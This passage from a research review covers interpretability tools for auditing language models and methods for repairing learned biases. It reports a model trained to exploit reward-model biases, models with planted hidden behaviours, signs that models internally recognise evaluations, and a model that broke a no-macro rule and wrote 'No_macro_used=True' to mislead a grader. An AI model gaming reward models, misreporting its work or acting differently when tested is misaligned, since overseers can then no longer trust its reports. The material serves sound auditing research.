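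The result may not carry over to every kind of model. A program can easily change the religion in a loan application, but changing one diffuse property of an X-ray and nothing else is much harder. The pipeline also changes one feature at a time, so it can miss a bias that appears only when two features occur together, such as a bias against older women but not older men or younger women. And because the model writes its chain of thought itself, we can infer little from its omissions about methods that examine the model's internal activity.

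## Whether reading a language model's internals reveals more

When a language model's stated reasons leave out something that influenced its decision, its internal activity may still contain traces of that influence. White-box tools let an auditor look for them. The main tests of these tools used behaviours such as flattery or a hidden political loyalty rather than discrimination, but in both cases the auditor has to find out what a model's output depends on without knowing where to look.

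### Three tools for turning activity into words

Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called an activation, for every token the model reads or writes. A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into features that people or other models have named. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cautions that a name that works well on one set of texts may fail on another.

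An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) made theirs from copies of the models they studied. The user writes a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" and puts a few placeholders in front of it. A program adds the recorded activations to the oracle's own activations at those placeholders. The researchers trained the oracles on about a million examples with known answers. The questions were about the instructions a model had received, whether a text had a certain property, or which words came before or after those whose activations were recorded.

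The oracles then had to answer a different kind of question. In one test, 20 models gave hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle found the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier white-box method.

A natural-language autoencoder writes a description of an activation and needs no question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built theirs from two further copies of the model under study. One copy turns the activation into a few short paragraphs, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from those paragraphs alone. Training rewards the pair for close reconstructions, which the researchers measure by the fraction of variance explained:

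$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\text{average of }\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\text{average of }\|h-\bar h\|^2}$$

Here h is the original activation, ĥ is the reconstruction, and h̄ is the average of all activations. The double bars stand for the length of the difference. If the average squared distance is 0.5 between activations and h̄, and 0.15 between activations and their reconstructions, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.5, or 0.7. The autoencoders for Anthropic's Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

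This score does not require the description to be true or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues kept the descriptions readable by first training the describing copy on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They had asked Opus to imagine what a language model would focus on while reading a passage, rather than summarise it literally. The descriptions still contain many false claims. For a passage about Korean royal history, one named a historical source that the passage did not mention. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were right more often than those that did not. The researchers therefore read the descriptions for repeated themes.

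Activation oracles make errors that are harder to spot, because the question suggests an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could change the scores by 10 percent. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) also notes that an oracle may simply reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that, in which case an auditor who already has the transcript learns nothing new.

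### The model with a hidden objective

Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, had teams investigate a model without telling them what was wrong with it. The model exploited the known biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. It had learned about these biases from documents describing an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 of them, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate and an aversion to telling users to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of them.

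*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams discovered the objective. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that success depended crucially on access to the training data. When researchers later replaced the human teams with an automated auditor, it succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the model's own data and failed with one trained on data that lacked the made-up documents. The sparse autoencoder may therefore have worked mainly as a complicated way of searching the training data for documents that revealed the objective.

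In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether an automated auditor could discover the model's objective without access to the training data. The auditor could talk to the model and use a natural-language autoencoder trained on general text. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), it succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time, compared with less than 3 percent without the autoencoder, even with other white-box tools. In a typical success, the auditor asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate, and found that the autoencoder's output described this as a known bias of reward models.

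This is an improvement, though more than four in five audits still failed. Earlier work had also helped the researchers choose which layer to read, by locating the idea of reward-model bias there. When they read a later layer, the descriptions mentioned individual biases but not the idea that connected them. Auditors who could search the model's initial training documents found the invented study almost at once, and the tool did not help them further.

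The tool helped auditors see what the model's odd behaviours had in common, but it did not significantly increase the number they found.

### What Anthropic found in its own models

Anthropic also used natural-language autoencoders to examine Claude models before release. One aim was to learn whether a model internally represents that it is being tested, since any behavioural audit could miss a bias in a model that behaves differently during tests. In a simulation where Claude Opus 4.6 could take destructive actions, such as deleting important files, the autoencoders' descriptions referred to an evaluation in 16 percent of transcripts, although the model never wrote that it suspected one. The figure was 26 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming problems, and below 1 percent in real conversations that users had agreed to share.

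Nobody can check these figures against how the model "really" represented the situation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote test questions to look like ordinary requests. The rate fell or stayed the same. It also rose and fell as expected when they strengthened or weakened the relevant internal activity.

The figures are more useful for comparing situations than for estimating how often a model suspects a test. The researchers read 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if any description mentioned an evaluation. If each description had a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so by mistake, they would wrongly count about 5 percent of transcripts. The low rate in real conversations suggests that such mistakes are rarer there, but those conversations also look less like tests.

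A more ordinary fault, closer to the learned biases in earlier sections, appeared in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one such transcript, the descriptions mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared in the user's message, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and they later found such examples. The model had apparently learned to treat subtle features of a person's English as signs of another native language. The wrong language was visible in the output, but the descriptions pointed to its cause.

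Other cases are harder to verify. Claude Mythos Preview used a macro, a kind of coding shortcut, after being told not to, and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. Descriptions of its internals referred to misleading a grader. The script already showed the broken rule and the false statement, so reading the internals added only an apparent motive. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that, in the audit of Claude Opus 4.8, the tool found cases in which the model seemed to reason about a grader although neither the prompt nor the output mentioned grading.

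These examples come from the company that built both the models and the tool, and it chose which ones to present. They show what reading a model's internals can contribute, but not how often the results are misleading. Three further tests from 2026 compare white-box tools with other methods across many cases.

### AuditBench: 56 models with planted behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta. Several were biases in the sense used here. One group of models subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, another criticised proposals to regulate AI, and another gave only positive feedback to users who worked for Anthropic. Some models learned their behaviour from documents about it and others from example conversations. Each combination of behaviour and training method had one version that revealed the behaviour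 fairly easily under questioning and one that was more resistant, making 56 models in total.

The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool. Each investigation ended with ten guesses and counted as a success if any of them was right. With ordinary chat alone, the auditor succeeded 35.5 percent of the time. The best tool, which was black-box, raised this to 58.0 percent. It used a helper model to write many varied openings, which the model under investigation continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format.

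The results for white-box tools depended on the type of model:

| Learned from | Resistance | Average effect of five white-box tools | Best black-box tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Lower | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% | 86.6% success |
| Documents | Higher | 3.5 points worse than chat alone | 82.6% success |
| Conversations | Lower | Almost none (about 34% either way) | Modest gain |
| Conversations | Higher | 3.8 points worse than chat alone | No tool gained more than 2.1 points |

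White-box tools clearly helped with only 14 of the 56 models, and even there the best black-box tool did far better. They could still make a large difference for individual models. For one model that opposed AI regulation, 1 of 16 investigations succeeded with chat alone, compared with 8 with the sparse autoencoder, 14 with the activation oracle, and 15 with each of two black-box tools. No white-box tool helped with the models that flattered Anthropic's researchers. For one of these models, 15 of 16 investigations succeeded with a black-box tool that had the model write the user's messages, because the invented users kept mentioning that they worked for Anthropic.

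The black-box tools may not keep their advantage on ordinary models. Having the model continue plain text worked best on models trained on documents that described their biases, presumably because it led them to reproduce those documents. An employer's hiring model was probably not trained on any description of its own bias.

### Pando: the same questions, with and without internals

An auditor with a white-box tool might outperform one without it only by asking the model better questions. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) removed this difference by giving every auditor the same ten answers from the model. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, based on ten facts. Each model followed a hidden rule that used between one and four of these facts. A third of the models learned to explain their rule truthfully, a third learned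 to give a false rule based on other facts, and a third learned no explanations.

One language model read the ten answers, along with the output of at most one tool, and worked out a rule. Another applied this rule to 90 new cases. The percentages of correct predictions were:

| Information beyond the ten answers | No explanations | Truthful explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
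| The model's own explanations | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plain gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Relevance patching is a refined gradient method, and circuit tracing is an attempt to map the chain of internal features that leads to an answer. When the explanations were truthful, asking the model worked best. When they were false or missing, the two gradient methods gave gains of 3 to 5 points, and the other white-box tools gave no reliable gain.

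The gradient methods were more useful for a bias auditor than these gains suggest, because finding a bias requires knowing only which facts a rule uses, not the exact thresholds needed to predict its decisions. The researchers scored how well these facts were identified using F1, a measure that penalises both missed facts and wrongly named ones. For example, if a rule uses three facts and the auditor names four, two of them correctly, then half of the named facts are right and two thirds of the true facts are found, giving an F1 of 57 percent. Relevance patching raised F1 from 61.6 to 78.4 percent without explanations, and from 64.2 to 75.6 percent with false explanations.

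Zhong and colleagues also examined what the tools were measuring. Whether a fact belonged to the rule accounted for 56 percent of the variation in relevance patching's scores, but at most about 2 percent for the sparse-autoencoder methods and the logit lens, which reads off the words already most likely at a middle layer. Nearly half the variation in the logit lens's scores depended on which fact was being scored. The lens was detecting that the model had read about the car's colour, for example, whether or not colour affected the decision.

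The gradient methods look less impressive next to a baseline from the same experiment. A simple program that was given the fact that the rule was a decision tree, but had no access to the model's internals, got 77.1 percent of predictions right without explanations. With false explanations it got 78.5 percent right, almost the same as relevance patching. So the ten answers already contained some of the information that the internals provided, but only for someone who knew what kind of rule to look for, which an auditor of a real model usually doesn't.

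The advantage of relevance patching also shrank as auditors got more answers from the model. It was about 10 points when they had only three answers. An auditor who can choose the inputs and run a model thousands of times, as in the search for hidden biases in loan decisions, has less to gain from reading its internals than an auditor with ten random answers.

### CHIVE: behaviours that nobody planted

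Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, studied behaviours that arise on their own. Their method, CHIVE, has four steps.

1. The program runs a model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collects 30 responses to each.
2. Another language model looks for unexpected behaviour in the responses.
3. An automated investigator edits the prompt in various ways and counts how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.
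4. A judge checks whether these experiments support the investigator's explanation.

The model Gemma 3 27B wrongly described a line of code in 26 of 30 responses. The code used the names "max" and "min" in a misleading way. When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30.

The researchers then asked other language models to predict whether an edit would change the behaviour. Some edits had changed its frequency by at least 50 percentage points and others by at most 15. The predicting model saw the transcript and the proposed edit, and in some conditions it could also consult one white-box tool up to five times. These are the AUC values for 1,294 predictions about Gemma:

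| Predicting model | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the three, and two of the tools made Gemini clearly worse. Consulting the tools more often did not help, and neither did a night of automatic adjustments to the instructions and settings. The result is more credible because Karvonen and Samuel Marks had little reason to want their own tools to fail. Karvonen also led the work on activation oracles, and Marks, who led the 2025 auditing experiment, co-wrote this paper and the papers that introduced the oracles and the natural-language autoencoders.

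The predictions changed when the tools were available, sometimes for the better. In one case, Gemma recommended building a chatbot on a small model that cannot write text. Opus first gave a 50 percent chance that reminding Gemma of the chatbot's purpose would change the recommendation. It lowered its estimate to 25 percent because the descriptions contained no sign that Gemma distinguished models that can write text from those that cannot. The reminder did not change the recommendation.

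In another case, a user asked what goals video streamers set, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so Opus wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Without the descriptions, Opus had leaned towards the correct answer.

Karvonen and colleagues examined 479 cases in which the edit changed the behaviour. The natural-language descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but explicitly stated that one caused the other in only 3 cases (0.6 percent). Weaker hints of a causal link were common but added almost nothing to what a reader could infer from the transcript.

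This test has two limits. Predictors could read the internals but not change them, since changing them would come close to running the experiment. That rules out some of the methods most likely to reveal causes. The researchers also kept only behaviours with a fairly clear cause in the prompt, and anyone who can run the model can test such a cause directly by editing the prompt.

### Why the results differ

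When a model has a planted behaviour, such as keeping a secret word, the word can appear in its activity even though nobody has mentioned it, so an auditor only has to notice that it doesn't belong. Karvonen and colleagues point out that naturally occurring behaviours usually depend on something in the prompt, which would show up in the activity anyway. Like the bright tags in the image experiments, planted behaviours may therefore make a tool look better than it is.

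Most of the biases in the loan experiment resemble the natural case. If an application includes the applicant's religion, a good description of the model's activity may well include it too, whether or not it affects the decision. The auditor needs to know whether the approval depended on religion, and statements about that were almost always missing.

How useful a tool appears also depends on what it is compared with. Auditors with the natural-language autoencoder did better than auditors who had neither the tool nor the training data, but the tool looked unnecessary when auditors could search the right documents. In AuditBench, white-box tools beat plain chat on some models but lost to a better way of prompting. A developer deciding what to spend money on needs a comparison with the best available alternative, which few of the favourable results include.

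Auditors also fail to use evidence they have. Some of the AuditBench models cheated on programming problems by writing code that fitted only the test cases. The sparse autoencoder displayed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another white-box tool pushed the models towards honesty, and they often confessed to faults they did not have. The auditor followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3 percent. The human data scientists who overlooked problems in their charts had similar difficulties.

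The same problem affects tools that don't read internals. In two thirds of the investigations where the auditor could write its own plain-text openings for a model to continue, it never tried to. When a helper model wrote the openings instead, the technique became the best tool in the test. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable auditors may narrow the gap. That would also help white-box tools if their output contains evidence that current auditors miss.

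But Bazzani and Mossing suggest that a model's activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different input. They showed a model 30 multiple-choice questions with a square marking the right answer, followed by one with the square next to a wrong answer. When the model got that last question wrong, they tested whether a description of its activity could reveal if the square was the reason. They also built an improved autoencoder that reads many layers at once and whose descriptions contain fewer false claims. It did better on most of their other tests but not on this one, and longer training did not help. They say other kinds of information might be present in the activations but go unreported because training does not reward the tool for reporting them.

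### The case for internals when words are unreliable

Defenders of white-box tools can reply that CHIVE tested them where auditors need them least, on questions an auditor can answer by changing the prompt and running the model again. No simple edit can show whether a model behaved differently because it suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested, and asking the model helps only if it answers honestly. Karvonen and colleagues accept this, but conclude that if the tools fail where researchers can check the answer, that is a bad sign for cases where nobody can.

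Pando gives defenders of reading models' internals better support. Auditors who relied on the models' false explanations named the irrelevant facts from those explanations more often than expected by chance (21.8 percent compared with 15.2), while auditors who used relevance patching did not. The models described their decisions falsely, but the gradients used in relevance patching still tracked the actual decisions.

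Internals can also contain information that a model does not report. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to identify an essay writer's native language. It was usually more accurate when it read descriptions of its own internal activity than when it read the essay. A model that detects this information could use it as a proxy for ethnicity while stating that it does not have it. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was even more accurate from the essay alone, so an auditor might not need the internals to learn that the essay reveals the writer's background. But only the smaller model's internals can show that the smaller model has detected it.

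Fraser-Taliente and colleagues defend a more modest use, in which the descriptions suggest hypotheses and other methods check them. They consider an unprompted mention of Russian stronger evidence than an answer to a question about Russian, since the question might have introduced the idea. In response, Karvonen and colleagues took four of the published cases, including the replies in Russian, and described only the behaviour to two older Claude models. In every case, the models listed the published cause among their first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. Karvonen and colleagues already knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made the guessing easier. Somebody also still has to find out which of the three guesses is right. Even so, asking a chatbot for a few guesses would cost an auditor far less than training two copies of a large model.

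*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues, presents the study of internal mechanisms as a path towards more reliable control of AI systems. It also acknowledges that it is unclear whether current methods are suitable or sufficient for the serious failures that behavioural tests handle badly.

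## Correcting a bias once found, and the biases nobody found

An auditor who has found and confirmed a learned bias still has a biased model. The main ways to repair it differ in what people must supply:

| Repair | How it works | What people must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Change the data | Train again on examples in which the cue no longer goes with the answer | Examples with and without the cue in every class, or a way to make them |
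| Edit a readable model | Redraw the term that carries the bias | A model with readable terms, and a decision about what the term should be |
| Train against wrong explanations | Penalise the model for relying on parts of the input that an expert has ruled out | Marks that show which parts are irrelevant |
| Suppress an internal feature | Neutralise the cue in the model's internal activity | Usually examples labelled by whether they contain the cue |

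In each case, someone has to know what the cue is, or at least recognise it when it appears.

### Editing a readable model

Editing is simplest in additive models like the one for pneumonia, because each feature has its own graph that a person can redraw. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes GAM Changer, a program that lets doctors redraw these graphs on screen. Working with a physician, the researchers used it to set the effect of asthma in the pneumonia model to zero, so that asthma no longer lowers a patient's predicted risk. They call this edit conservative, since one could argue that asthma should raise the risk.

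They also removed the drop in predicted risk above age 100 by giving patients over 100 the same score as slightly younger ones. The program immediately showed that the edit affected 28 of 5,000 sampled patients, and that the model now wrongly classified two of the 28 as likely to die. The affected patients were disproportionately women, who live longer on average.

People can't judge such an edit by accuracy alone, because a model that ignores a true pattern in the records may score slightly worse on them and still be safer to use. They have to use their own judgement, and they disagree. Wang and colleagues had seven data scientists edit a model of loan repayment that gave applicants with almost no debt a lower score than applicants with a little more. Two raised the score and two left it alone. One participant worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they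 want". GAM Changer keeps a record of every edit, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it can't prevent someone from adding a bias on purpose.

### Correcting a network through its explanations

A deep network has no graphs to redraw, but experts can correct its explanations. In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) let experts do this and then retrained the network to match the corrections. Their main example was a network for detecting a fungal disease in sugar beet leaves from hyperspectral images, which record many more wavelengths than ordinary photographs. It was 99 percent accurate, which seemed too good for such a difficult task. Heatmaps showed that it recognised infected samples by the nutrient gel (agar) under the pieces of leaf, even when the leaf had visible spots. Measurements confirmed that the gel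 under infected leaves reflected light differently from the gel under healthy ones.

A plant biologist decided that the background was always a wrong reason. The researchers therefore marked the leaf tissue in each image and retrained the network with an extra penalty. Leaving out a standard term that keeps the weights small, training now minimised

$$L=L_{\text{answers}}+\lambda\sum_d (A_d\,g_d)^2$$

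Here L<sub>answers</sub> is the usual penalty for wrong answers, and λ sets the strength of the new penalty. A<sub>d</sub> is 1 at places in the image that the expert has ruled out and 0 elsewhere. The gradient g<sub>d</sub> measures how sensitive the network's output is to its internal activity at place d. If g is 0.5 on the leaf and 0.4 on the gel, the leaf adds nothing to the new penalty and the gel adds 0.16λ. Training can reduce the new penalty only by making the network less sensitive to the gel.

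| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperspectral images, unchanged | 99% | 95% |
| Hyperspectral images, background replaced by its average | 81% | 87% |
| Hyperspectral images, background replaced by the average of the whole image | 50% | 82% |
| Colour photographs, unchanged | 89% | 87% |

This repair lowered the score on the unchanged test images, so a developer who looked only at those would reject it. The tests with a replaced background show the benefit, and they do not depend on heatmaps. That matters because the penalty acts on the explanation. If the explanation were unfaithful, training could improve the heatmap while the network kept using the gel.

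The correction did not fully work for the network trained on colour photographs, which kept using the background under every setting the researchers tried. They think this is because the corrected hyperspectral network relies mainly on light outside the visible range, which the photographs do not record. A network can stop using a spurious cue without losing much accuracy only if the data contain enough of the real evidence.

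Schramowski and colleagues also tested a method that changes the data and needs no access to gradients. When an explanation highlights an irrelevant part of an image, a program makes copies of the image with that part randomised and the label unchanged. They tried this on pictures of clothing in which the shade of a small patch revealed the label during training but was random in the test. Test accuracy rose from 48 to 82 percent with one altered copy per image, and to 85 percent with three. The experiment used a simulated user who marked every irrelevant part correctly, which a real user might not do.

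### Five repairs compared

Delzer and Bender compared five methods on the same biased image classifiers:

- **Deep feature reweighting (DFR)** retrains only the network's last layer, on a small set of images in which every combination of class and cue is equally common.
- **Group DRO** retrains the whole network and gives more weight to the groups on which it does worst.
- **P-ClArC**, a method by Anders and colleagues, finds the cue's direction in the network's activity, much as TCAV does for stripes. It then moves every image to the same position along that direction.
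- **RR-ClArC** retrains the network with a penalty on its sensitivity to that direction.
- **Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD)** alters each image just enough to change the network's answer. A teacher judges whether the right answer has changed too. If it hasn't, the altered image joins the training data with its original label.

The first of the five tasks was artificial. The network had to judge the brightness of a small square, and the cue was the brightness of the background. The next two used portraits. In one, the network had to recognise smiles, with the boldness of a watermark as the cue, and in the other it had to recognise blond hair, with gender as the cue. The last two were medical. The network had to detect breast cancer in tissue samples whose colour differed between two hospitals, and to judge the maturity of ovarian follicles, with their size as the cue. The first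 four tasks had two versions each, which made nine tests in total.

Delzer and Bender deliberately made the tests hard. Apart from the follicles, each had only 1,000 images for training and validation, and the rarest combination of class and cue had eight training images and two validation images. They measured accuracy separately for the four combinations and averaged the results. The table gives the mean of these averages across tests, in percent:

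| Method | Nine tests, correct cue labels | Five tests, correct cue labels | Same five tests, cue labels from SpRAy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 64.7 | 63.7 | 63.7 |
| DFR | 68.8 | 69.6 | 65.7 |
| Group DRO | 71.3 | 71.0 | 70.2 |
| P-ClArC | 75.2 | 77.6 | 74.3 |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9 | 79.1 | 75.8 |
| CFKD (uses no cue labels) | 84.1 | 85.0 | 85.0 |

The three explanation-based methods did better on average than DFR and Group DRO, and CFKD came first in six of the nine tests. CFKD was also the only method that helped substantially when the cue was gender.

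Bender is one of the inventors of CFKD, and the comparison favours it in the choice of teacher. CFKD needs no labels for the cue, but it needs a teacher to judge altered images. Here the teacher was a second network, which the researchers had trained on balanced data without the bias. It judged four altered images per original, about 4,000 in most of the tests. A hospital that had such a network would not need to repair the biased one, so in practice a human expert would have to do the judging. CFKD also failed in one of the cancer tests. Average accuracy did not improve, and accuracy for the worst group fell from 42.1 to 36.2 percent. Delzer and Bender could not find out why, because they lacked the expertise to tell whether the altered tissue looked right.

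The other four methods require labels showing which images contain the cue. Such labels rarely exist, so Delzer and Bender tried to obtain them with SpRAy, the method that sorts heatmaps into groups. This worked almost perfectly for background brightness, but in four of the nine tests, including both with gender, it produced no usable labels. In one watermark test, SpRAy labeled 30 of the unsmiling faces as having a bold watermark, and only 20 percent of these labels were correct. Automatic clustering almost never gave good labels, so the researchers drew the groups by hand, knowing which cue they were looking for.

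Poor labels can make a repair harmful. With labels from SpRAy, RR-ClArC reduced the average accuracy on the follicles from 72.5 to 68.8 percent. Part of the problem was choosing the best of many repaired versions with so little validation data, since a version can classify two rare images correctly by luck.

SpRAy also grouped some images by cues that nobody had planned, such as a black bar across some tissue samples and the background colour of the portraits. Delzer and Bender had no labels for these cues, so they could not test whether the networks still relied on them after the repair. Their results cover only one type of network and one cue at a time.

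### Editing race and gender inside language models

People who screen job applicants with a language model can try the simpler repair of telling it not to discriminate. Earlier studies found that this was enough. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether it still worked under more realistic conditions.

Researchers gave models résumés that differed only in signs of the applicant's race or gender, such as the name, along with one of four instructions against bias. In this simple test, the models invited each group at nearly the same rate. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include: the company's name and location, text from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. The rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, even with the instructions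 against bias. For Mistral Small 24B, the gap between Black and white applicants grew from 2 to 11 points. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men.

The bias was also hard to predict. When the prompt included text from Meta's careers page and asked for a simple yes or no, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o favoured Black applicants by 6 to 9 points. The gap disappeared when the models had to reason before answering, but returned when the researchers also asked for only the top 10 percent of applicants. That last test used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone. Removing Meta's remarks about diversity made little difference. The models' written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, even for 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision flipped.

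Karvonen and Marks then edited the internal activity of four models with public parameters:

1. They ran a set of invented decision scenarios through the model in versions for different groups, and recorded the average activity for each group in every layer.
2. They subtracted one group's average from the other's. After some rescaling, the difference gives a direction for race, and another for gender.
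3. They calculated the midpoint between the two groups along each direction.
4. While the model reads a résumé, a program moves its activity to this midpoint, at every token and in every layer.

For one direction, the last step is

$$v'=v-(\langle v,u\rangle-b)\,u$$

Here v is the original activation, u is the direction (with length 1), and b is the midpoint between the averages of the two groups along u. The angle brackets stand for the position of v along u. If the averages lie at 2 and 6, the midpoint is 4, so an activation at 5.5 moves to 4. The parts of the activation at right angles to u stay the same.

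The edit reduced the differences in interview rates to less than 1 percentage point in most cases and less than 2.5 in all. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network. The models had favoured applicants from Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over those from Georgetown and Emory. The directions came from a separate set of texts that had nothing to do with these colleges, yet removing them greatly reduced the gap. This suggests that the models were using the college as a proxy for race, although a college can also signal other things, such as prestige.

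The cost to other abilities was small for two of the models and larger for the others, as measured by MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam:

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% |

In settings where the models had shown no bias, the edit changed the overall acceptance rate by at most 1.8 points. But setting the directions to zero instead of the midpoint severely damaged the Gemma 3 models. Karvonen and Marks cite an earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan, which only halved the racial bias in two smaller models and carried over poorly to differently worded prompts.

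This is stronger evidence for white-box methods than most of the detection experiments, but the researchers made the white-box edit only after paired-input tests had found the bias, and they knew which two attributes to remove. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) reports that language models also penalise disabled applicants, and an edit for race and gender would presumably leave that bias in place. The experiments did not show whether the edited models chose better candidates. An employer who can use a model only through a company's interface also cannot edit it this way.

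A difference between groups may also remain when interview rates are equal. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found no significant differences in hiring rates between demographic groups, but it did find differences in the internal signals that influence hiring decisions. Such a difference might affect decisions in another setting, as happened when Karvonen and Marks added the careers pages.

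Other edits of this kind have had mixed results. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, switched off sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma 2 9B. Removing the features that contributed most to the model's answers reduced race and gender stereotypes about professions, and the model could still recognise demographic groups from names. In a task about education, removing features chosen in the same way increased the overall bias, and removing features chosen by their correlation with the group worked better. Kauffmann and colleagues removed the parts of an early layer of the image model CLIP that responded most to text, which largely restored its accuracy on the pictures with added logos. Because they changed the foundation model itself, the classifiers built on it did not need to change.

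### When the explanation looks right

People object when they see that an explanation is wrong. Schramowski and colleagues showed 106 participants a simulated model learning to sort tiny black-and-white pictures. Participants trusted it less when its explanations highlighted the wrong pixels, even once all its answers were right. But the researchers had told them the correct rule beforehand. In practice, a user may approve every explanation because none of the images they check contains the cue the model wrongly relies on.

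Linhardt, Müller and Montavon (2023), in *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks*, studied this case. Their user has a finished network from another company and a limited set of images. The network classifies these images correctly, and the heatmaps highlight the right things. Repairs that act on a known cue would leave this network unchanged, because the user has found nothing to correct. Linhardt and colleagues propose keeping what the approved explanations rely on and weakening the network's response to everything else:

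1. The user collects images with correct answers and acceptable explanations. The main tests used 700 per class.
2. A program runs them through the network and records how active each unit is.
3. It multiplies the activity of each unit i by a factor c<sub>i</sub> between 0 and 1, which is smaller for units that were less active.
4. It chooses the strongest setting that does not reduce accuracy on the user's own images by more than a fixed margin, which was 5 percent in the main tests.

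The factor is

$$c_i=\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i^2]}{\mathbb{E}[a_i^2]+\lambda}$$

Here a<sub>i</sub> is the unit's activity, 𝔼 is the average over the approved images, and λ sets the strength of the correction. The formula comes from jointly minimising the change in the approved explanations and the network's sensitivity to each unit. If λ is 1 and a unit that detects horses has an average squared activity of 9, its factor is 0.9, so it changes little. A unit that responds only to source tags was never active on the approved images, so its factor is 0, and a tag in a later photograph can no longer affect the answer through that unit.

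In practice, one unit may respond to both horses and tags. An improved version therefore finds the directions in which the network's activity varies most across the approved images, then weakens those in which it hardly varies.

Linhardt and colleagues tested the method by adding the cue to every test image, whatever its class. A network that recognised handwritten digits lost about 30 percent of its accuracy when the cue was a few pixels in the corner. After the repair, the cue made almost no difference, and accuracy stayed within 4 percent of the original level. For skin lesions, where the cue was a coloured patch, only the improved version of the method raised accuracy by more than 10 points, and the network still depended on the patch to some extent. Retraining the network on images without the patch barely helped. For mountain bikes, where the cue was a grey frame and had only a small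 effect, no method helped.

The method also worked on text. The researchers added the sentence "But that's just my unrefined opinion" to a quarter of the positive film reviews in the training data. They then repaired the model using 2,000 reviews without that sentence.

| Test reviews | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 92.4% | 90.1% |
| Sentence added to every review | 50.0% | 88.8% |

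The improved version even worked on digits when the cue was blur, the kind of cue that heatmaps and TCAV had struggled to reveal in X-rays and dog photographs. It can do this because it doesn't require anyone to see the cue. However, the digits are much simpler than those images.

The main risk is that the method also removes useful features. Linhardt and colleagues applied it to a network that recognised blond hair, using 200 approved portraits of people with blond hair and 200 of people without. The original network had treated shirt collars as evidence against blond hair. The repaired network relied on collars much less and recognised more blond men and more blond people wearing neckties. But it recognised fewer blond people in hats or in blurred pictures, where the hair is hard to see and weaker cues had helped. In a hospital, the method could make a network ignore a rare but real sign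 of disease that was missing from the approved scans, just as it makes the network ignore a tag. This is more likely when the set of approved images is small.

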